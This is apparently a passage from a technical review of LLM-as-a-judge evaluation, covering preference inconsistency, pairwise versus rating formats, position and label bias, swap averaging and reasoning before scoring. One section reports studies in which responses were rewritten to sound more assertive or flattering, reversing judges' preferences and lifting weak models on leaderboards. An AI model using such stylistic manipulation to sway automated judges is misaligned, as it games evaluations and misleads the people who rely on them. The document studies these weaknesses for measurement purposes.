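Three responses form a circular triple if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. In every other set of three, exactly one response beats the other two, so the number of circular triples is the total number of sets of three minus the number of sets with such a winner. For example, four responses contain 4 sets of three. If the responses have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, 3 of those sets have a winner and 1 is circular. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of circular triples to the largest number possible. Four responses can have at most 2 circular triples, so the coefficient in this example is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

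That is a poor result, because a judge that chose at random would also average a coefficient of 0.5 with four responses. Such a judge would create a circle in a quarter of all triples, and its coefficient would be close to 0 with many responses.

A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. A judge that picked a random order for each run and stuck to it would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would differ between runs. Pokharel and colleagues tested three models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest circles, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Neither measure detects a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response.

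Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent triples in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. The rates in *TrustJudge* look higher because they are the share of sets of four or five responses with at least one contradiction. For sets of five, the rate was 15% for Llama-3.1-70B, 24% for GPT-4o and 55% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Most of these contradictions involved ties, for example when the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, but preferred A to C. This is less serious than a circle because a judge can produce it while ranking the responses consistently, for instance by scoring them 8.4, 8.0 and 7.6 and declaring a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.5.

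*TrustJudge* also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the judge's choice of winner. Adding up the probabilities from both orders before choosing the winner cut the contradiction rate for sets of five to 4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is automatic, because breaking a tie removes the contradictions that depend on it. Agreement with human-checked labels also rose by 1 to 7 points. But a tie counted as an error whenever the label named a winner, so even breaking ties at random would have helped on those pairs.

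Comparisons can also contradict ratings. With ratings from 1 to 5, *TrustJudge* found conflicts in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, including pairs that were rated equally but had a winner in the comparison. Replacing the written ratings with averages based on token probabilities reduced the conflicts to 15.8% for Llama-3.1-70B and 23.2% for GPT-4o, so coarse ratings explain only a small part of the disagreement for GPT-4o.

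### How many calls does it take?

The table shows how the number of calls grows with the number of responses, n.

| Method | Calls | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response | n | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Compare all pairs in one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 90 | 9,900 |
| Compare each response with one baseline | n | 4 | 10 | 100 |
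| Rank all responses in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each comparison also has a longer prompt than a rating, because it contains two responses. In one of Landesberg's tests, comparing all pairs among four responses used 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as rating each response.

Leaderboards often reduce the number of judge calls by comparing every model with one baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that the ranking can depend on which baseline is used when the judge's preferences are inconsistent. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave more stable rankings.

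Some methods rank responses without comparing every pair. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes several, including averaging each response's win probability over a random sample of comparisons, and a search based on merge sort. An ordinary merge sort needs fewer than 600 comparisons for 100 responses. But it relies on consistent answers, and one wrong verdict can put a response far from its proper place. Fitting scores to a random sample spreads the effect of each error over many comparisons.

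Ranking the whole list in one prompt takes the least compute, and it can work well with a strong judge. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o ranked the six responses to each MT-Bench question together, it put 86.8% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 83.2% for expected ratings from scoring each response separately.

The drawback is that other responses in the list can affect how the judge ranks a pair. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3 models rank three responses, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7–11% of cases when the replaced response came last, and in 14–17% when it came first.

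### Does comparing reveal differences that ratings miss?

In Landesberg's main test, described earlier, GPT-5 rated each of four responses separately. Using these ratings to pick the best response achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain, even though they had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. In 99% of cases, at least two responses shared the top rating. GPT-5 found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

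Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses side by side, with ties allowed, and compared the results with its separate ratings of the same responses.

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Both columns benefit from 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad response. (The 21.1% is for choosing between two responses, so its closeness to the best-of-4 result is a coincidence.)

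In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same rating, but their reference scores differed. When it compared the two responses directly, it picked one as better in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish between many responses that it had rated equally.

Comparing responses in one prompt may do more than break ties. In a separate test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five sampled ratings for each response. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top rating from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Seeing the responses together may help the judge detect things it misses when it reads them separately. For example, R1 and R2 give conflicting explanations, and seeing both might prompt the judge to consider which one is true.

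The results for choosing among four responses are less clear. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the responses by their wins captured 51.3% of the possible gain, while ranking them by ratings captured 20.7%. But almost none of those prompts had results for all six pairs, and Landesberg treats this test as exploratory. Comparison did worse in a stricter test that used complete sets of pairs. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each method captured.

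| Judge | Prompts | Four ratings | All six pairs | Pairs on the ratings' token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six calls cover each pair in only one order, so position bias may have lowered the pairwise results. The samples are also small. Using all six pairs gave worse results than using fewer, which suggests a lot of noise. GPT-5's ratings captured 79.8% of the gain here and 21.0% in the main test, so something other than the format must have differed between the tests. Still, the gain on separate pairs does not guarantee a gain in best-of-4.

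*Ordinal Credit Assignment* compared the formats using judges that read descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The simulator's reward determined which attempt was better. The table gives the judges' accuracy, with half credit for ties.

| Judge | Rate from 0 to 10 | Compare two | Rank the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

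The direct comparisons covered only 823 of the 6,792 pairs. On those pairs, they were 8 to 10 points more accurate than the ratings. Flash, the stronger model, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking attempts but slightly worse at rating them.

The ratings tied on about half of the pairs. On the rest, they were right about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, calculated from the published figures. Ties therefore explain much of the gap. No format did much better than chance on attempts of nearly equal quality.

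All the accuracies are low, partly because the simulator gave no landing bonus while the engines were still firing slightly. The judge's instructions didn't include this rule, so some of the judgments counted as errors were reasonable.

These comparisons can also serve as a training reward without fitted scores. Each attempt's reward is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents. The paper used Flash-Lite's rankings to train a controller to land on the left half of the pad. The controller learned to go left, but it landed in only 27% of its attempts, compared with 92% for a controller trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training, almost every attempt crashed, and Flash-Lite couldn't identify the better of two similar crashes.

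Rewarding wins also ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose one action always scores 0, while another scores 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of the comparisons, although its average score is −1.1.

A single comparison can also make a difference look more certain than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models rated both responses in each pair, and the ratings differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. The models still chose winners when comparing the responses directly, but on many questions their choice changed when they repeated the comparison. The probabilities of "A" and "B" can reveal this uncertainty.

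Expected ratings may offer much of the benefit of pairwise comparison with less computation. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge political texts, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons were more accurate than written ratings from 1 to 9, but expected ratings were at least as accurate as the pairwise scores. The reference scores came from people's pairwise comparisons, which, if anything, should have favoured the pairwise format.

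### Why does style matter more in a comparison?

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a change of style could reverse a judge's preference. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. Its instructions were to leave the facts and numbers alone and not to correct any mistakes. The judges then evaluated the pair again.

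The rewritten response became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when they rated each separately. The three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. Averaged over the styles, the rate for direct comparison was 33% for Llama's 3B model and 38% for its 70B model.

A likely reason is that a comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the responses. If they are about equally good, tone may be the most visible difference.

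These reversals are not necessarily errors. Some of the original preferences may have been wrong or nearly even, and some readers may prefer the new style. The ratings were also coarse enough that a small shift in the judge's opinion might not change them.

In another of the paper's tests, the judges had to decide which response followed three formatting rules that software could check. One response followed all three, and the other broke at least one. When the rule-breaking response had an assertive tone, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B became much less accurate at comparing the two directly, especially if it broke only one or two rules. Their accuracy when rating each response separately barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the 35% figure because here the judges chose the response that was objectively worse.

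The effect can also change a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on ratings changed much less. Similarly, R2 could gain on R1 by stating more confidently that the sky reflects the ocean.

### Do small judges need a different format?

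The table gives the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' four judges in each format when they answered without reasoning first, using the average over the token probabilities. "Both rated" means the judge rated both responses in one prompt.

| Judge | RewardBench: separate | RewardBench: both rated | RewardBench: A or B | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: both rated | MT-Bench: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
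| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 83.2% | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o did better when it chose between the responses than when it rated them separately. The three small judges did much worse. Prometheus's 33.4% is so far below chance that it probably reflects a failure to follow the prompt rather than a real preference for worse responses.

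Wang and colleagues suggest that only stronger models can benefit from seeing both responses together. Asking the small judges to rate both responses in one prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because they had to assess each response before comparing them. They recommend direct comparison for large judges and separate ratings for small ones, though this advice may not hold for newer models of the same size.

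The results on RewardBench's difficult chat questions also fit the findings about style, since many of the wrong answers were written to look appealing. Llama's separate ratings were right on 58.8% of these pairs, but its direct comparisons were right on only 44.1%, so it chose the worse answer more often than not. GPT-4o scored 79.8% with separate ratings and 79.4% with direct comparison, but only 70.8% when it rated both responses in one prompt.

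## How much does the order of the responses matter?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. It can decide the verdict when two responses are close in quality, but rarely when one is clearly better. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels most of it. Judges differ widely in how strong the bias is and in which position they favour, so developers need to measure it for their own judge and task.

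### The swap test

To measure the bias, researchers show the judge the same pair twice, with R1 first and then with R2 first, and convert each verdict from a position to a response. An unbiased judge picks the same response both times. If the judge picks the same position both times, its verdict has reversed.

Noise can also reverse a judge's verdict when the responses are swapped, so the share of pairs that reverse does not by itself prove position bias. Suppose a judge picks one response with probability p in either order, independently each time. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q, the verdicts disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of all pairs changed winner, more than this kind of noise alone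 can explain. The rates for its Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, which could mean either noise or mild position bias.

The direction of the reversals helps to distinguish noise from position bias. Noise should favour each position equally often, while position bias favours one more often than the other. *OSCAR* (2026) measures this by adding together the scores of whichever response comes first in each order, then subtracting 1. The result is 1 if the first position wins both times, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the same response wins both times. Because both orders contain the same two texts, the measure isn't skewed if the better response usually comes first.

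Position bias can also be mistaken for a judge's favouritism toward its own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters*, a Gemma judge chose the first response about 88% of the time. Without that figure, its disagreement with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons might look like extreme favouritism.

### The bias as an offset

A simple model treats position bias as a constant added to the log-odds. Let d be the log-odds in favour of R1 if order had no effect, and let b be the advantage of coming first:

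log-odds for R1 when it comes first = d + b

log-odds for R1 when it comes second = d − b

A negative b means that the judge favours the second position. Suppose d is 0.4 and b is 1.5. R1's log-odds of winning are 1.9 when it comes first and −1.1 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.87 and 0.25.

One order alone can't separate preference from bias, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show. A probability of 0.87 could equally come from an unbiased judge with d = 1.9. With both orders, half the sum of the log-odds gives d, and half the difference gives b:

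d = (1.9 − 1.1) / 2 = 0.4

b = (1.9 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.5

Averaging the log-odds therefore recovers the unbiased probability, the sigmoid of 0.4, which is 0.60. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.56. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this model, whenever b and d are both nonzero, the averaged probability is too close to 0.5 but on the correct side of it, so both averages pick the right winner.

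The two averages pick the same winner even if the model is wrong, so either works when only the winner matters. R1's mean probability is above 0.5 exactly when its probability in one order exceeds R2's probability in the other, which is also exactly when R1's two log-odds add up to more than 0.

The choice of average matters more when the strength of the preference counts. With d = 2 and the same b, averaging log-odds gives 0.88 and averaging probabilities gives 0.80. Averaged probabilities also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If response A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the averages for those two pairs imply that A beats C with probability 0.78, but the average for A and C is 0.80. Such a small error rarely matters for a ranking. With averaged log-odds, however, a probability very close to 0 or 1 in one order can dominate the result, and a probability recorded as zero makes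 it infinite.

In this model, order matters most for close pairs because the verdict reverses only when d is smaller in size than b. With d = 2 and b = 1.5, R1 wins with probability 0.97 when first and 0.62 when second, so the winner stays the same. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that position bias is most pronounced when the responses are close in quality. Close pairs would reverse more often even if b were the same for every pair, so reversal rates are hard to compare across datasets.

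### Position or label?

Most prompts label the first response A and the second B, so swapping the responses changes both the position and the letter of each. A preference for the letter "A", called label bias, therefore causes the same reversals as a preference for the first position. To separate the two, researchers can add prompts that label the first response B and the second A.

Suppose that the offset of 1.5 consists of 0.5 for coming first and 1.0 for being called A. With d still 0.4, R1 has these log-odds:

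| R1's position | R1 labelled A | R1 labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Moving R1 from second to first place raises its log-odds by 1.0 under either label, which is twice the position effect. Changing its label from B to A raises them by 2.0, twice the label effect. An ordinary swap test compares only the 1.9 and the −1.1, so it measures the two effects together. The average of those two values is still 0.4, so swap averaging removes both effects without separating them. Separating them is useful mainly for improving the prompt, since neutral labels could reduce a label bias but not a true position bias.

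### When the offset is not constant

Swap averaging recovers d only if both responses gain equally from coming first. Suppose d is 0.4 and R1 gains 1.5 from coming first, but R2 opens with a very confident claim about the ocean and gains 2.5. R1's log-odds are then 1.9 when it comes first and −2.1 when it comes second. Their average is −0.1, which wrongly favors R2. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.49, which also favors R2. The swap test can't detect this, because a constant offset of 2.0 and a slight preference for R2 would produce the same two values.

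Averaging the two orders still works when the offset varies between pairs, provided it is the same in both orders of each pair, because it cancels within the pair. Subtracting one estimated offset from every single-order result does not work then. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline in both orders. Coming first added 8.6 percentage points on average, but the advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25.0, so a single correction of 8.6 points would leave large errors for some systems.

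### What to do when the two orders disagree

The simplest rule counts a reversal as a tie. In the example with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.25, R1 wins one order and R2 wins the other, so each gets half a win. *Who Judges Matters* notes that this removes position-following but weakens the preference signal. The rule ignores that R1 won by a wider margin when listed first (0.87) than R2 did (0.75). Swap averaging uses that difference to pick R1.

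Wang and colleagues tested two ways of combining a model's judgments from both response orders. Llama-3.1-8B compared the responses in each order, with ties allowed and written reasoning before each verdict. One method took the most probable verdict in each order and averaged the two verdicts. The other averaged the two probability distributions and then took the most probable verdict.

| Method | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
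|---|---|---|
| Choose a verdict in each order, then combine | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| Combine the distributions, then choose | 73.1% | 78.1% |

The gain comes entirely from pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed, because the timing makes no difference to accuracy when they agree. With half credit for ties, a gain of 16.4 percentage points suggests that the verdicts differed on at least about a third of the RewardBench pairs. Even on these pairs, the probabilities helped identify the better response.

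Naming a winner in uncertain cases did increase the squared error on RewardBench, from 0.240 to 0.265, when Wang and colleagues combined the distributions before taking the most probable verdict. Taking the mean of each distribution instead gave 73.2% accuracy with either timing and lower squared errors of 0.207 and 0.222. The mean keeps the strength of each preference, so it does not depend on combining the orders first.

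Averaging both orders should help only a little if the judge rarely changes its preference when the responses are swapped. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both on 1,850 pairs and concluded that averaging is "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". One judge, Qwen3.6, lost accuracy because a pair counted as an error if either order gave an invalid reply. It had answered 67 pairs correctly in the original order but gave no valid reply in the other. Using the valid reply alone would have avoided these losses but left any position bias in those results.

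*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) argues against relying on the average alone. It reports reversals and ties as a separate "order-sensitive" category, since they identify comparisons the judge cannot resolve. A mean probability of 0.56 can come from 0.87 in one order and 0.25 in the other, or from 0.57 and 0.55, and only the first pair shows a strong effect of order. Software can store both probabilities and still use their average as the score. The paper also treats the two orders as one observation, because counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

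### Estimating the bias from unbalanced data

Swap averaging doubles the number of calls, and older datasets often contain only one order. DIAL instead adds an offset for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates the offsets together with the scores. (Statisticians introduced this version of the model in the 1970s.)

The method can estimate the position bias b even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named response shown first each time, and its log-odds for the first response are 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9. The score differences around the circle sum to zero, so the total of 4.5 equals 3b, and b is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from each log-odds value leaves score differences of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. This calculation assumes the judge's preferences are consistent, since a circular preference would look like position bias.

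Some designs make the offset impossible to estimate. If every system appears first against the same baseline, no comparisons form a circle, so a weak baseline and an advantage for coming first would produce the same results. A constant offset would raise all the systems' scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but the variation in *Ask Which, Not How Good* suggests that the offset isn't constant.

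Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on simulated judges that saw one response of each pair first 75% of the time. With 20,000 judgments, the typical error in the estimated offsets was 0.04, compared with 0.68 when the model assumed no bias. When they then let the offset vary between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 1, the rank correlation with the true human scores fell only from about 0.97 to 0.93.

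On real data, Cai and colleagues took the five most order-sensitive of their judges and kept only 5% of the swapped judgments. Pooling the judgments without regard to order made predictions of human preferences markedly worse, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable. These tests excluded ties, which made up 7–11% of the judgments. DIAL also uses a sample of human comparisons to adjust the scores, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

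The correction is most useful when one order is much more common in the data. If every pair appears in both orders, swap averaging gives the same winners as the correction under the model and needs no fitting.

### How biased are recent judges?

Zhang and colleagues had three models compare news summaries in both orders and estimated each model's position bias. Their log-odds formula doubles the bias parameter, so the table converts that parameter to b. The table also shows how often each model would pick the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties, and the number of observed reversals in each direction.

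| Judge | b | Picks first of two equals | Reversals favouring first | Reversals favouring second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 45% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 24% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 1% | 1 | 794 |

All three estimates show a bias toward the second response, although DeepSeek's is small enough to be consistent with no bias. For Claude Haiku, a summary shown first would need a lead of more than 4.7 in log-odds to be preferred. Combining the three judges using a single response order would not remove the bias, because all three lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biases cancel when judges with opposing biases are combined.

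The favoured position can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, but the second response on the summaries. Although the sample is small, the reversal is a reason not to reuse a correction from another task. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models on three datasets and found offsets that varied substantially in size and direction.

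Even the most capable models often give inconsistent verdicts when the responses are swapped. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight leading models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pair contained the same answer with the same advertisement inserted at different points. The judges compared the two versions on qualities such as how smoothly they read, and could declare a tie. A consistent judge would prefer the same version in both orders or declare a tie both times. The swap error was the share of comparisons in which this did not happen.

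The average swap error was 31.4%, and even the best judge's was 24.4%. The average was higher when the advertisement had no "sponsored" label (33.9%) than when it had one (28.9%). Swap error counts noise as well as position bias, so it does not measure how strongly the judges favoured one position.

These rates are probably higher than for ordinary responses, because the versions differ so little. A change from a tie to a narrow win also counts as an error, although it is less serious than a reversal.

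*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges on 439 items and found no position bias in any of its language-model judges from 2026, although it did find the bias in all eight judges of another kind, which it calls typed decision models. This is compatible with the previous, less favourable result, because a judge can give inconsistent verdicts on nearly equal pairs without favouring either position overall. Together, the two results suggest that systematic position bias has weakened in some newer models, but that a verdict from only one order is still unreliable when the responses are nearly equal.

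### Ratings depend on order too

The order of the responses can't affect a judge that rates one response at a time. But many prompts list the possible ratings with a description of each, and the order of that list can affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats such a prompt as a multiple-choice question.

The researchers gave six open models a scale from 1 to 5 and showed each text with ten different orders of the options, so that every rating appeared twice in each position. A model that always gave a text the same rating would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows how often the models chose the first and last positions. It also shows how the correlation with human ratings changed when the researchers averaged over the ten orders instead of repeating the usual order ten times. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically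 significant.

| Judge | Stories: first / last | Stories: change | Summaries: first / last | Summaries: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26% / 19% | +0.075 | 28% / 17% | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% / 21% | +0.021* | 20% / 21% | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22% / 21% | −0.009* | 21% / 24% | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% / 24% | +0.076 | 18% / 23% | +0.011* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21% / 25% | −0.004* | 22% / 24% | +0.035 |
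| Gemma 3 27B | 14% / 29% | +0.070 | 12% / 31% | +0.027 |

GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first option and Gemma 3 27B towards the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. The counterpart of label bias here is a bias towards a particular rating, such as 4, wherever it appears in the list. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the text, the rating and the position, and the position term significantly improved the fit in 23 of 24 judge–dataset combinations.

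Balancing the order improved agreement with people in 8 of the 12 cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps judges with a strong bias. That fits the results for stories, but on summaries Qwen3.5-9B gained more than the much more biased Gemma 3 27B.

Some of the improvement from averaging over different orders may come from breaking ties rather than from reducing bias. At a temperature of 0, repeating the same prompt ten times gives nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that can break ties. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

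The order of the options can change which response a system selects. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top response on 15–41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average bias, the top response changed on 21–38% of prompts. Ties between whole-number ratings may account for some of these changes.

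Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

The order of the criteria also matters in prompts that ask for several ratings at once. When Xu and colleagues reordered criteria such as coherence and relevance, a criterion's place in the list significantly affected its rating in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, when Qwen3.5-9B rated summaries. Rating each criterion in its own prompt avoids this effect but requires more calls.

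## Should the model reason before it gives a score?

Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate when the judge has something to check, such as a calculation, and the benefit is clearest for models trained to reason. It also makes the token probabilities less informative, because the reasoning usually determines the score before the judge writes it. When an ordinary instruction-tuned model rates responses, the expected rating is often more accurate without reasoning.

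### What does the last token measure?

A model samples its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before a verdict, token by token. A second run can therefore produce a different argument, and the probability of "yes" at the end depends on which argument came before it. The overall probability of a verdict is an average over all the arguments z that the judge might write:

P(verdict) = sum over z of P(z) × P(verdict | z)

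This average is called the marginal probability. A single run gives only P(verdict | z), where z is the argument the judge wrote in that run.

Suppose a judge is asked whether R2, the ocean explanation, is a good response (the numbers are illustrative). In 60% of runs, its reasoning mentions the scattering of light, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.02. In the other 40%, its reasoning accepts the ocean explanation, and "yes" has a probability of 0.97. The marginal probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.40. A single run gives 0.02 or 0.97, so the judge looks almost certain even though another run could reverse the result.

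Once the reasoning has settled the verdict, averaging token probabilities is only slightly more precise than counting verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from ten runs estimates the marginal probability with a standard error of 0.147, compared with 0.155 for the fraction of "yes" verdicts in the same runs.

Either estimate uses far more output tokens than a direct answer, which takes one. Ten arguments of 200 tokens each take 2,000, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 90 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for many runs, because it repeats one argument instead of averaging over many.

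The probability that a judge gives without reasoning is a different quantity from the marginal, because reasoning can lead the judge to a conclusion it would not reach directly. Only experiments can show which is more accurate.

### Ordinary judges often rate better without it

Wang and colleagues ran their four judges with and without a chain of thought. None of the four is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write long reasoning before it answers. The researchers also measured the spread of the score distributions for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and it was always smaller with a chain of thought.

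Accuracy fell along with the spread. When the judges gave ratings and the mean was used as the score, they did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without it, so reasoning removed nearly all of Llama's gain from using the mean instead of the mode. For ratings of single responses, the mean beat the mode in 14 of 20 comparisons with reasoning and 19 of 20 without it.

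By contrast, small judges that had to choose between two responses did better when they reasoned first. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The reasoning may have helped partly by getting the model to give a usable answer. It may also have made the model assess each response before choosing, as rating both responses in one prompt seems to do.

Wang and colleagues used one reasoning prompt for each setting and compared direct answers with verdicts based on a single chain of thought. They did not average verdicts over many chains, which might have restored some of the lost accuracy.

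### Do reasoning models change the result?

Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same weights. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three small models on RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives each model's accuracy without and with reasoning.

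| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and took 1.8 times as much computation. The increase in computation is modest because the judge has to process both responses with or without reasoning. The delay grows by a larger factor because a model generates tokens much more slowly than it processes input tokens.

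Other ways of using more computation helped the 4B model less. Combining several verdicts without reasoning tripled the computation and added only 0.9 points. Those verdicts come from the same distribution, so combining them reduces noise but can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took about eight times the computation and gained 4.5 points.

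Safety was an exception. The 4B model reached 95.3% with a written rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. Whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy, and a model can't infer that policy by reasoning alone.

Reasoning also made the 4B model's verdicts more stable. The share that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. Reasoning also raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when another model padded the worse response with extra text.

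*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning produced the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In some of the failures the researchers examined, the reasoning had introduced irrelevant considerations.

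Since the two modes often agree, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to turn reasoning on only when it is worth the extra computation. The network bases this choice on numerical representations of the request and the two responses, and is trained to maximise accuracy within a fixed computation budget. In the sky example, reasoning might help a judge detect the physics error in R2, but it would probably add little if one response were obviously off topic.

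Larger models may need the reasoning less. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found that smaller models benefited more. At about 30 billion parameters, reasoning did not significantly improve InternVL3.5's judgments. It improved Qwen3-VL's judgments of reasoning tasks but slightly worsened its judgments of open-ended answers. The subject also matters. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually improved judgments of legal answers in Chinese, whatever language the model reasoned in.

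### Judges trained to reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning to rate responses from 0 to 9. They treated the ratings of a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. The judges without reasoning learned to predict the rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and ratings, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate ratings.

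The researchers varied the length of the reasoning by training three 8B judges on examples that gpt-oss-120b produced at different effort settings. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

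Each step made the reasoning nearly five times as long, but the first added 6.1 points and the second only 3.4. A 14B judge trained to answer directly reached 87.8, or 89.7 when its prompt included rubrics from gpt-oss-120b. On fixed responses, a larger judge with good instructions did as well as a smaller one with long reasoning.

For direct comparison, reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 79.8% to 85.0% before the extra training, and from 90.0% to 94.8% after it.

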